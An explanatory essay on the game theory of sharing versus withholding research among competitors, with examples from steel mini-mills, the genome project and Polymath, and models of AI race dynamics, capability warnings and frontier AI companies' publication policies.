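Suppose Ana and Ben are now engineers at rival companies, and in each round each finds a technique that the other lacks. A technique is worth 10 to any company that uses it, and 4 more to a company that has it to itself. If Ana and Ben both share, each company has two techniques, worth 20. If neither shares, each has one exclusive technique, worth 14. If Ben shares and Ana doesn't, her company gets 24 and his gets 10. These payoffs follow the scheme in von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988).

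Ana gains 4 by keeping quiet once. If Ben then never shares again, she loses 6 in every later round, because she gets 14 instead of 20. If each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, she can expect one more round, so her expected loss is 6, which is more than she gained. If the chance is 25%, she can expect only a third of a round, and her expected loss falls to 2. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 40%, which is the extra value of exclusive use divided by the value of shared use.

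| Extra value of exclusive use | Each gets if both share | Each gets if neither shares | Loss in each round after a refusal | Sharing can last if the chance of another round is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 40% |
| 9 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 20 | 22 | None | Sharing never pays |

If both engineers know which round is the last, neither will share in any round. Neither has anything to lose by keeping quiet in the last round. Both can foresee this, so they also have nothing to lose by keeping quiet in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. One unusually valuable discovery can also end the exchange. With a 90% chance of another round each time, Ana expects nine more, and she would lose 54 in total if Ben kept quiet in them. She would still keep quiet about a technique if having it to herself were worth more than 54.

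The threat works only if Ben notices that Ana is holding something back. She can always say that she has found nothing.

### Answering a request and presenting in public

Scientists face a similar choice when a competitor asks them for data or a cell line. In the 2009 version of their model, Haeussler and colleagues found that sharing is more likely if the scientists expect a longer relationship, if the prize for solving the whole problem is smaller, and if they are evenly matched.

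In a later version, *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues shortened the game to two rounds. One scientist asks for help and may be able to return it later. Retaliation is impossible after the second round, so the scientist returns the favour only if the damage to their reputation from ingratitude would exceed the effort of helping plus the resulting loss of a chance at the prize.

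Presenting an unpublished result to everyone can bring useful comments and public credit, but someone may use the result without acknowledging it. Suppose Ana has solved 30% of a problem worth 100 and presents her work, and another researcher then finishes the problem. The second researcher keeps 70 if they credit Ana. If they claim everything, they keep 100 if nobody objects, but get nothing and lose a reputation worth 50 if somebody does. Crediting Ana is therefore the better choice if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If each bystander has a 5% chance of exposing the false claim, it takes five bystanders to exceed that level. If only Ana and the second researcher are working on the problem, there are no bystanders to expose a false claim, and Ana should present her work only if the comments are worth more than the lead she gives up.

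Haeussler and colleagues tested these ideas with a 2007 survey of 1,173 academic bioscientists, about four-fifths of them in Germany and the rest in the UK. Those who saw tougher competition in their field were less willing both to answer requests and to present unpublished results. Professors were more willing than untenured academics to answer requests, which fits the theory because they can expect to stay long enough for the favour to be returned. They were no more willing to present unpublished results.

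Members of large teams answered requests more readily but presented less. Haeussler and colleagues suggest that a large laboratory can prepare materials more cheaply and gets enough comments from its own members. The difference in answering requests disappeared when they left out the very largest teams. Scientists who thought patents important for their reputation shared less both on request and in public, especially in public. Only 13% of publishing scientists and 20% of inventors responded, and their answers record what they said they would do.

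### Know-how trading between steel mini-mills

Mini-mills melt scrap in electric furnaces to make steel. In the 1980s von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 of the roughly 40 American producers, and ten said their staff routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another company whom they had met at a conference. Some companies trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

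The engineers enforced reciprocity by choosing whom to help. They didn't keep count of favours, but they traded only with people who knew something useful, and a company that closed its plant to visitors could expect other companies to do the same to it. Engineers received no public credit for helping, but they could ask for help in return later and might become better known to possible employers. Companies outside the network learned nothing, so the information spread much less widely than it would have through publication.

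A competent engineer could usually have worked out most of the know-how, given time and money, so having it exclusively was worth little. One company had a more valuable secret, a way of rolling a shape that no other mini-mill could make. The company earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years, when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to produce. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Engineers may therefore share more than their employer would like, because they gain the goodwill while the company bears the loss.

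Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they too exchanged most know-how freely, but stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract and resumed after the government awarded it. This is to be expected from the payoffs, because exclusive use of a technique is worth much more when rivals have no time to rediscover it before the deadline.

The evidence comes from a few interviews in which companies described their own behaviour. The one mini-mill that did not trade, Quanex, made specialty steels and said that secrecy was normal among its competitors. Pilot interviews also found little or no trading among makers of powdered metals. Trading evidently depends on the industry, but it does not require altruism or a contract.

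### The Bermuda rule

The Human Genome Project relied on its funders to make competitors share. Successful biomedical researchers had previously kept their data for as long as they could, according to the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and endorsed a rule that large sequencing centres should release any assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. In April 1997, the US National Human Genome Research Institute adopted a rule that its grantees release stretches of at least 2,000 letters within 24 hours (NHGRI, 2003).

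*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists studying a nematode worm, who had long shared unfinished data to check its quality and avoid duplicating work. Early release also made it harder for anyone to patent the raw sequence. Opponents objected mainly that scientists needed more than a day to find errors. The official reports describe the vote as unanimous, but the geneticist Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had supported the rule.

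The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, could enforce rapid release because they paid for 90% of the human sequencing and made it a condition of their grants. The centres also had to compare what they had promised with what they had released, and could reserve new regions of the genome only in proportion to their recent output. A centre that held back data risked embarrassment and the loss of its funding and its place in the project. Compliance was still uneven, and in 1997 some centres released data only once a quarter.

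A funder like this changes Ana and Ben's payoffs in a single round, so sharing can be the better choice even if they don't expect to meet again. If keeping quiet gains 4 but puts a grant worth 50 at risk, a 10% chance of losing the grant is an expected loss of 5, which outweighs the gain.

Credit was harder to arrange, because other scientists could analyse a sequence before its producers did. From December 2000, NHGRI let anyone use the unpublished data for any purpose except publishing a large-scale analysis before the scientists who had produced the data. Scientists disagreed about this restriction, and in 2003 the institute proposed to remove it. It asked users to cite the source of the data, and encouraged the centres to publish a description of each project at the start so that users would have something to cite. It also admitted that it could not guarantee that the centres would be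 the first to analyse their data. The centres could accept this more easily than most scientists, because they had large grants to produce the data and, as the institute noted, little direct competition.

### The Polymath projects

Participants in the Polymath projects shared partial results without a funder to punish anyone who withheld them. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together in public. The first project sought a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear in any large enough part of a many-dimensional grid. Participants posted small ideas as comments, including ones that had failed. Gowers asked anyone with a promising idea to explain it and let the group try it, rather than work on it alone for weeks. The group had a proof in about six weeks.

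The group published its papers under a collective name, D. H. J. Polymath. Individuals got credit through their signed and dated comments, which let anyone check who had suggested what. This made stealing ideas risky, because any reader could notice. But a collective paper offers limited help to a young mathematician who needs publications under their own name, and nothing prevented people from working privately.

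In 2013 one of the projects set out to improve a result by Yitang Zhang, who had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The group reduced this figure to 4,680. James Maynard, working independently with a different method, reduced it to 600 and published the result alone. He then joined the project, which reached 246. Someone with a strong idea could therefore still earn individual credit first and collaborate later. The stakes were also only academic, because the result had no commercial value.

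### Sharing with a laggard to prevent a race

The leader in a race with a very large final prize might share some of its technology to persuade a competitor to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, two states are developing AI. Ordinary discoveries are useful immediately, and one will eventually be a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both states.

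Under the proposed agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far apart they are. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, while a leader that is very far ahead has little to fear and no reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. It fails when the lead is one discovery, because the laggard prefers to race, and when the lead is three or more, because the leader prefers to race.

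The size of the gap matters in this way when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable and the final stakes are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway, and if they are worth too much, the bargain is impossible at any gap. Higher final stakes can help make the bargain possible because they make the leader more afraid of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing in their example to a quarter, the leader refused to share at any gap.

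Paying a laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing technology with it succeeds. As the leader pulls further ahead, the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, and eventually the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will not agree to stop. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible.

Verification is difficult because the laggard may do research secretly and the leader may hide discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can sometimes hold despite either problem. Secret research may not be worthwhile for a laggard that is already receiving technology, particularly if the breakthrough is far off and an accident would reveal the cheating. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. But an honest leader may have nothing new to share after a run of bad luck, and the laggard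 will treat this as cheating. Stafford and Trager also assume that both sides can measure a unit of knowledge, which would be hard in practice.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology, a condition they insisted on after the United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a simple ban. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The example is weaker than it looks, because alliances also discouraged states from building weapons, and some studies have found that civilian assistance made weapons programmes more likely. The treaty also has inspectors, while an agreement on AI would have to start without them.

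### What carries over to frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies resemble the mini-mills in several ways. There are few of them, so each can remember who has helped and who has refused. They work on similar problems for years, and many of their researchers have studied together or worked for the same employers. An engineer who knows why a friend's training run at another company keeps crashing could save the friend a week by explaining it, with little harm to their own company.

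The stakes are much larger, however, and the leading companies are nearly always in the position of the aerospace engineers before a contract. A method that puts one company ahead for three months may lose most of its value once competitors have it. In the table above, a technique whose exclusive use adds 9 to a shared value of 10 is worth sharing only if the chance of another round is at least 90%. If the companies think each new generation of models has a 15% chance of settling the race, the chance of another round is only 85%, and they will keep such techniques to themselves. They could still share techniques whose exclusive use adds only 4.

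Reciprocity is therefore plausible for fixes to common software, hardware faults and some information about dangers, but not for the methods that determine who leads. Von Hippel gives the hazards of dioxin as an example of information that chemical companies might usefully share. AI companies have a comparable arrangement in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members exchange safety information.

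A stricter rule like the one agreed in Bermuda would need somebody able to punish companies that withheld results. No outside funder pays for 90% of frontier AI research on condition that the results are public. A government could attach such a condition to its contracts or to permission to operate, but a company would comply only if it valued the contract or permission more than its lead. The Polymath model is even less suitable, because it depends on people who value getting credit for a result more than keeping it secret.

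Stafford and Trager's bargain fits the high stakes better, but companies would struggle to make it. There are several laggards, so persuading one to stop leaves the others in the race. Open-weight releases already give all of them some recent technology for free. A company that sells AI models would also give up much of its business if it stopped research, and competition law might forbid the agreement. Governments could negotiate such a bargain more easily because they can offer other benefits and restrict several companies at once, but they would still have to verify that the research had stopped.

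## What an announcement tells a rival

A leader gives up a lot if it hands over technology to persuade a laggard to stop, but it may be able to discourage one simply by announcing a success. A disclosure can reveal the method, the fact that the problem can be solved, and the discoverer's position in the race. A research paper usually reveals all three. A public demonstration can keep the method secret, and a rumour may reveal only that somebody has succeeded.

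Learning the method almost always helps a rival. The rest of the announcement can lead the rival to slow down or give up (deterrence) or to speed up (pursuit).

### News that a problem can be solved

Announcing a success encourages rivals who doubted the problem was solvable, but they also learn from it that they have fallen behind. Suppose Ben is racing Ana. Winning is worth 100 to him, and continuing would cost him 30. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the next step is possible, and that if it is, he and Ana are equally likely to win. His chance of winning is therefore 20%, so his expected winnings are 20, less than the cost of continuing, and he is about to give up.

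Ana then announces that she has completed the step, without explaining how. If her lead still leaves Ben a 35% chance of winning, he now continues. If it leaves him a 15% chance, he still quits, with even less reason to continue. Ana's news makes the race more attractive to Ben whenever his new chance of winning is above 20%, so the risk of encouraging him is greatest when the step had seemed hopeless.

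A company may want to hide a success from a rival that is becoming discouraged. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2018) study two companies that don't know whether the first of two steps is possible. Research on that step costs money every month, and either company can quit. A company that discloses a solution earns a reward for the step but also gives its rival the method.

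As in Halac and colleagues' public contest, the longer nobody reports a success, the more both companies doubt that one is possible. Song and Zhao prove that, in the only symmetric equilibrium, a company discloses an early success, withholds a later one, and quits if it has not succeeded by a certain date. A company hides a late success because its rival will probably quit soon, and the company can then work on the second step alone. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) found the same pattern in a model where companies are also unsure how strong their rivals are.

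The rival in such a race may abandon a problem that somebody has already half solved. Song and Zhao find cases where a single company is more likely to finish the project than two competitors, because competitors who fear they are behind quit too early.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a model by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) in which a milestone shows both that a project is feasible and that its owner's lead has grown. Companies in the model disclose a milestone when the lead discourages rivals more than the proof of feasibility encourages them. News of progress can also encourage rivals, as when rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere prompted OpenAI to start its own effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days.

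### News of who is ahead

If everyone already knows that a problem is solvable, a rival's reaction depends mainly on how close the rival is to solving it. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two companies that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each company chooses how hard to work, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A company can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, as Samsung did with a video of its folding phone.

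The table shows how hard Ben works when he always knows Ana's position. It comes from solving Kocourek's equations for a fairly difficult project, with Ben's effort at the start of the race set to 100.

| | Ana has made no breakthrough | Ana has made one |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has made no breakthrough | 100 | 71 |
| Ben has made one | 156 | 212 |

Ana's breakthrough reduces Ben's effort by 29% if he hasn't made one himself. If he has, it increases his effort by 36%, because the two are now level and whoever works harder will probably win. When progress is secret, Ben will already have guessed at Ana's position, so her announcement will change his effort less.

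Ana therefore benefits from an announcement only if she expects Ben to be behind and to stay there. Kocourek finds that companies announce a first breakthrough immediately if the research is hard, and never if it is easy, since the rival will soon catch up. For research of intermediate difficulty, each company would like the other to announce first. Once one company has announced a breakthrough, the other keeps its own breakthrough secret, because revealing it would make the leader work harder. Ding reports that Kocourek and Kováč (2026) also examine when news of progress makes a rival give up.

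Kocourek leaves out leaks of the method and doubts about feasibility. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) allows for leaks. In it, the leader has an intermediate result and must decide whether to develop it into a product. The follower can't see how good the result is or whether the leader has dropped the project. Publishing costs a little and gives away useful information, so only a leader who intends to continue would publish.

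Suppose Ana and Ben each have a result with a quality between 0 and 1. The value of a finished product is, on average, halfway between the quality of the result and 1. Development costs 0.6, and if both finish, competition reduces the value of each product by a fifth. Ben should then continue if his result is above 0.2 and Ana has given up, or if it is above 0.5 and she hasn't. His result is 0.3, so he will quit if he becomes certain that Ana is continuing and learns nothing else.

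But Ben also learns from what Ana publishes. Suppose it lets him close half the gap between his result and hers. If Ana's result is 0.6, his rises to 0.45 and he still quits. If hers is 0.9, his rises to 0.6 and he continues as a stronger competitor. So publishing makes Ben quit when Ana's result is fairly good, but backfires when it is excellent.

Gill finds this pattern when development costs are moderate and competition between finished products is weak. If development is cheap, publishing won't make the follower quit, so the leader says nothing. If development is expensive, the leader can publish whenever it continues, because publishing always makes the follower quit. With moderate costs and strong competition, the leader doesn't need to publish. The follower is already cautious because it assumes the leader is continuing.

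Companies seem to announce products partly to show commitment. Gill quotes a January 2003 press release in which Boeing said that naming its planned 7E7 airliner signalled its commitment to developing it. Gill also cites a study of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% of them at least six months before launch. The companies may not have been trying to deter rivals, since announcing early can also persuade customers to wait instead of buying a competitor's product.

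Deterrence is probably weaker among frontier AI companies than these examples suggest. The leading companies are closely matched and have invested too much to leave, so news that one of them is slightly ahead is more likely to make the others work harder. An announcement might well deter a small company that has not yet raised money for a large training run.

### Risk-taking in a close race

A company that wants to catch up can spend more or take fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI system, which can go faster by neglecting safety. It concludes that the danger increases when teams know where their rivals stand, although one might expect this knowledge to make them behave more sensibly.

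Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best performance is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome too. In their model, two states each divide their effort between performance and safety, and the winner's neglect of safety can cause a disaster that harms both.

A lot depends on how much a small lead matters. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally capable and take every precaution. Each has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and there is no risk of disaster. If Ana cuts her precautions by a fifth, she performs slightly better, but she would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if she won.

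| | Ana's chance of winning after the cut | Her expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no cut | 50% | 50 |
| Luck mostly decides the race | 55% | 44 |
| A small lead nearly always decides it | 98% | 78 |

Ana keeps her precautions if luck matters most and cuts them if a small lead is decisive. Ben can reason the same way, and if both cut precautions, neither gains an advantage.

Publishing each side's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the rivals are far apart, the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. If they are level, both take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer overall when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, unless small leads are highly decisive, which is the extreme case behind the result of Armstrong and colleagues.

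AI development may be near that extreme when companies are scaling up a method everyone knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be more decisive when a new technology iterates on an existing one, and luck to matter more when researchers are still looking for an idea that works.

Withholding results can also be dangerous, because people may think a rival is closer to success than it is. Albert Einstein encouraged the United States to study atomic weapons, but said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

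Secrecy can also undermine a mutual slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is high enough, the companies can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

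An agreement to develop AI at a safe pace is harder to sustain the longer companies can keep new models internal, because a longer delay makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the safe pace is half the maximum speed and models stay internal for six months. A company that secretly goes at full speed then gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed research before its rival can respond.

Under these models, regular reports on internal capabilities could help companies that are already trying to slow down together, but could make a highly decisive race more reckless if nobody intends to slow down.

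### A warning that also signals progress

A company that warns people about a danger may unintentionally reveal its position to rivals. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. The warning gave defenders reason to act, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding.

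Ding published a model of this kind of warning in November 2026. Ana and Ben now each run an AI company. Ana's company has tested an AI model and found proof of a dangerous capability. It may also have reached a technical milestone that puts it ahead of Ben's company, though Ben could still catch up. Ana knows whether her company has reached the milestone, but Ben doesn't.

Ana can publish the proof or say nothing. Before publishing, her staff have to check the evidence and remove details that would help attackers. If she publishes, defenders protect their systems. Ben sees whether there is a warning, then decides whether to speed up his next investment, for example by starting a training run earlier. The warning proves that the danger exists but gives no direct evidence about the milestone. But Ben knows that advanced companies are more likely to make dangerous findings.

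The table explains the model's symbols and gives a value for each.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | The share of dangerous findings that advanced companies make | 0.6 |
| u | The chance that Ana is advanced at which accelerating just pays for Ben | 0.5 |
| K_H | What Ana loses if Ben accelerates and she is advanced | 2 |
| K_L | What she loses if he accelerates and she is not advanced | 1 |
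| C | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning (any cost from 0 to C is equally likely) | 10 |
| b | What Ana gains from a warning, through better protection and any reward | 1 or 2 |

Ben's threshold, u, depends on what he can gain by accelerating. Suppose he gains 10 if Ana is advanced, because he may win customers she would otherwise have taken, and nothing if she isn't. Accelerating costs him 3, and the confirmed danger adds an expected loss of 2, since an accident would hurt his company too. He breaks even at a 50% chance that Ana is advanced.

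Now let b be 2. If Ben ignored every warning, Ana would publish equally often whether or not she was advanced, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced companies. That is above his threshold, so ignoring them would be a mistake. If he accelerated after every warning, an advanced company would gain 2 and lose 2 by publishing, leaving nothing to offset the work of preparing the report. Only less advanced companies would then publish warnings, so Ben would have no reason to accelerate.

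In equilibrium, Ben therefore accelerates after some warnings and not others. The share x is

x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

The threshold b† is the benefit at which Ben would start to accelerate after every warning. Here it is 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. Ben accelerates after half of the warnings if the benefit b is 2, and after a quarter if b is 1.

When b is 2, an advanced company expects to lose 1 from Ben's reaction, so it publishes if the report costs less than 1, which happens 10% of the time. A less advanced company expects to lose 0.5 and publishes 15% of the time. Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, advanced companies make 600 and publish 60, and the others make 400 and also publish 60. When Ben sees a warning, the chance that it came from an advanced company is therefore 0.5, which is his threshold, so he is willing to accelerate sometimes and not at other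 times.

When the benefit b is 1, companies publish only 60 of the 1,000 findings as warnings, and Ben accelerates 15 times. Doubling b to 2 doubles the warnings to 120 and quadruples the accelerations to 60. The larger benefit would draw in more advanced companies, but Ben responds by accelerating more often, which deters just enough of them to keep his belief about who sends warnings at 0.5.

If q were no higher than u, Ben would never accelerate, because even a random dangerous finding would be too weak a sign of progress. If q is higher than u, as it is here, a legal duty to publish every finding would make him accelerate every time, because advanced companies could no longer withhold theirs.

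When b is no higher than K_L, as in the example where b is 1, the model also has an equilibrium in which nobody publishes. Companies stay silent because they expect Ben to treat any warning as proof that its sender is advanced. Ding argues that this silence is unlikely to last, because less advanced companies lose less from pursuit and would have more reason to break it.

### Subsidies for warnings

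A government that wants more warnings might pay for them, but a warning can also lead a rival to speed up its work, which can cancel the benefit. In Ding's numerical illustration, defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while the rival's faster work raises it by 4. The next table applies these figures to the example above, per 1,000 dangerous findings.

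| Benefit of reporting (b) | Warnings | Share followed by acceleration | Accelerations | Change in expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25% | 15 | −1.2 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 37.5% | 34 | −1.35 |
| 2 | 120 | 50% | 60 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 180 | 75% | 135 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 100% | 240 | +2.4 |

A subsidy that raises b from 1 to 2 doubles the number of warnings but prevents no more accidents, and one that raises b to 4 causes accidents. An official who counted the warnings and checked how advanced their senders were would miss the problem, because only Ben's behaviour changes.

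Warnings are safer when companies are not paid to publish them. A company whose only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would also harm it will stay silent if it expects its rival's reaction to create more danger than the warning removes. Ding proves that voluntary warnings must then reduce the risk of an accident, even though some lead the rival to pursue the same work. The proof no longer applies if the company also gains publicity from the warning, and it may not apply if the warning protects the company's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

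The best subsidy for publishing warnings depends on how much the company would lose in an accident. A company with little to lose publishes too few warnings, and a modest payment makes everyone safer, but one with a great deal to lose already publishes enough, and any payment increases the risk. Ding counts only accidents here, not the value of getting new technology sooner.

### Reporting without the rival's knowledge

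A confidential channel lets a company warn defenders without alerting its rival. If this were the only way to report, and it never leaked, the rival would have nothing to react to. Companies would then report whenever the benefit exceeded the cost of preparing the report.

However, a confidential channel may reach fewer defenders, and companies will usually still be able to publish. Suppose b is 2 for a public warning, which lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and 1.8 for a confidential one, which lowers it by 2. An advanced company that reports confidentially gives up 0.2, but avoids a loss of 2 if Ben would have accelerated after a public warning. In equilibrium, Ben accelerates after 10% of public warnings, which makes the company indifferent between the two channels.

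| Per 1,000 dangerous findings, with b at 2 | Public warnings only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | 120 | 152 |
| Confidential reports | 0 | 32 |
| Accelerations | 60 | 15 |
| Change in expected accidents | −1.2 | −4.6 |

Only advanced companies use the confidential channel, but some still publish, and half of the public warnings come from them. If all advanced companies used the confidential channel, Ben would stop reacting to public warnings, and those companies would go back to publishing for the larger benefit.

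Similarly, in Ding's own example, adding a confidential channel reduces the share of public warnings that cause pursuit from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. If a government pays the same for both kinds of report, it can also raise the payment without making public warnings dangerous on balance, because the payment doesn't affect the choice between channels.

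This is the most useful practical result in the model, but it depends on the channel staying confidential. Some recipients may work closely with competitors, and a sudden increase in software patches could reveal that somebody has made a discovery.

### Anthropic's warning and OpenAI's response

In Ding's model, a warning reveals nothing directly about the sender's capability, so the rival has to infer it. Anthropic, however, published summaries of Mythos Preview's benchmark results with its warning, so competitors could read about its performance. It shared the details of unpatched vulnerabilities confidentially, and only with those who could fix them.

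On 14 April, a week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted cybersecurity users access to its models. The programme had existed since February, and OpenAI may already have planned to expand it, so the timing doesn't establish that OpenAI was trying to catch up. Giving defenders wider access is also different from speeding up research on more capable models.

Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Even if it did, the records couldn't show whether OpenAI reacted to the warning or to the benchmark results. An investigator would need to compare what OpenAI did after 7 April with the training runs and releases it had scheduled before then.

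Ding's model has only one sender and one rival, but other companies were also watching. A real warning could prompt several of them to accelerate at once, making publication riskier than in the worked example. A company might also stay silent, hoping that another would report the same danger and bear the consequences. Ding also considers a case in which the sender doesn't know the rival's cost of accelerating. A higher reward then makes the rival slightly more confident that a warning comes from an advanced company, but it still increases both warnings and pursuit.

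The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If a warning showed that its sender had an unbeatable lead, the rival would have less reason to accelerate, and advanced companies would be the most willing to publish. Anthropic's competitors evidently didn't regard its lead in April as unbeatable, since they kept developing rival models.

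## What AI companies publish and what they keep

Anthropic's competitors learned from its April announcement how well Mythos Preview performed. Frontier AI companies publish a lot about their models' performance because good test results help sell the models. They publish much less about how they train them, which is what a competitor would most like to know. In the 2010s, several leading companies published both their test results and their training methods.

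### Why a company would publish

Permission to publish helps a company recruit, and many scientists will accept lower pay in return for it. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much pay biologists gave up for it when looking for permanent research jobs. The best scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom to publish, so comparing salaries between scientists can hide this difference. Stern therefore compared 166 offers made to 66 people, each of whom had received at least two. Employers that allowed publication offered the same person about 25% less than employers that did not.

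The estimate is rough because it depends on the dozen or so job offers that did not allow publication, fewer than 10% of the total. The discount was also smaller and less certain when Stern left out academic jobs. AI researchers may value publication more or less than biologists do.

Companies can also benefit from what outsiders do with a published method. Other researchers test, correct and extend it, and the company can use their improvements. If enough people adopt the method, it becomes a standard, and new recruits already know how to use it. If a company that has fallen behind finds a method that the leader keeps secret, publishing it reduces the leader's advantage because everyone else can use the method too.

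When a company publishes a result, competitors get it without paying for the experiments behind it. Suppose a company has 200 researchers who would each cost $1 million a year if they could not publish, but would accept 25% less if they could, saving the company $50 million a year. They write 100 papers a year. Ninety-five of these would each cost the company $100,000 in lost advantage if published, but the other five describe methods worth $20 million each while they stay secret.

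| Policy | Saved on pay | Lost to competitors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Publish everything | $50 million | $109.5 million | −$59.5 million |
| Publish all but the five most valuable papers (researchers accept 20% less) | $40 million | $9.5 million | $30.5 million |

The company does best by publishing 95% of its papers and withholding the other 5%, which contain 91% of the commercial value. It can therefore become much more secretive while publishing almost as many papers. But withholding papers is hard on the researchers who wrote them, and they may leave for a competitor and take what they know with them.

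### From the transformer to product secrets

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). Google's 2017 paper on the transformer came out of this arrangement. As late as 2022, Google's sister company DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, Sifted reported, citing figures from the start-up Zeta Alpha.

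OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, starting with a smaller and less capable version. From GPT-3 onwards, it kept secret its training procedures and its models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. Much of the industry did the same, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Google changed its publication policy. Early the next year, it told its researchers they could publish findings only after the company had had a chance to use them in products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites The Washington Post for this rule, says Google was partly reacting to a concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

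OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because AI as capable as a human would be too powerful to give away.

By February 2024, some leading companies were asking staff to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic told Albergotti that it would still publish all its safety research but would, for competitive reasons, hold back findings about capabilities. Meta was then the main exception, publishing its research and releasing the weights of its Llama models. But in 2025 it released Llama 4 without a technical report, as Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) points out.

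### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish research. Current and former researchers described a stricter review process and a publication embargo. Under the embargo, staff had to wait six months before publishing research on the company's strategic AI priorities, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Google DeepMind slows down publication of machine learning & AI research* (2025).

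An embargo is a compromise between the company's interest in a lead and the researcher's interest in credit. Suppose a method is worth $5 million a month to Google as long as no competitor uses it, and competitors would take a year to find it on their own. Waiting six months to publish preserves $30 million of the $60 million that complete secrecy would be worth, and somewhat more in practice because competitors need time to apply what they read. The researcher still gets a paper, but if somebody else has a 5% chance each month of publishing the same idea, the researcher has a 26% chance of losing priority during the embargo.

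Delaying publication also affects how hard companies race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model in which companies that immediately publish all their capability findings work from a shared frontier. None can then get ahead by speeding up, so each has more reason to consider the danger its research creates for all of them. If companies publish after a delay, each has a head start until it publishes, which restores some of the incentive to race.

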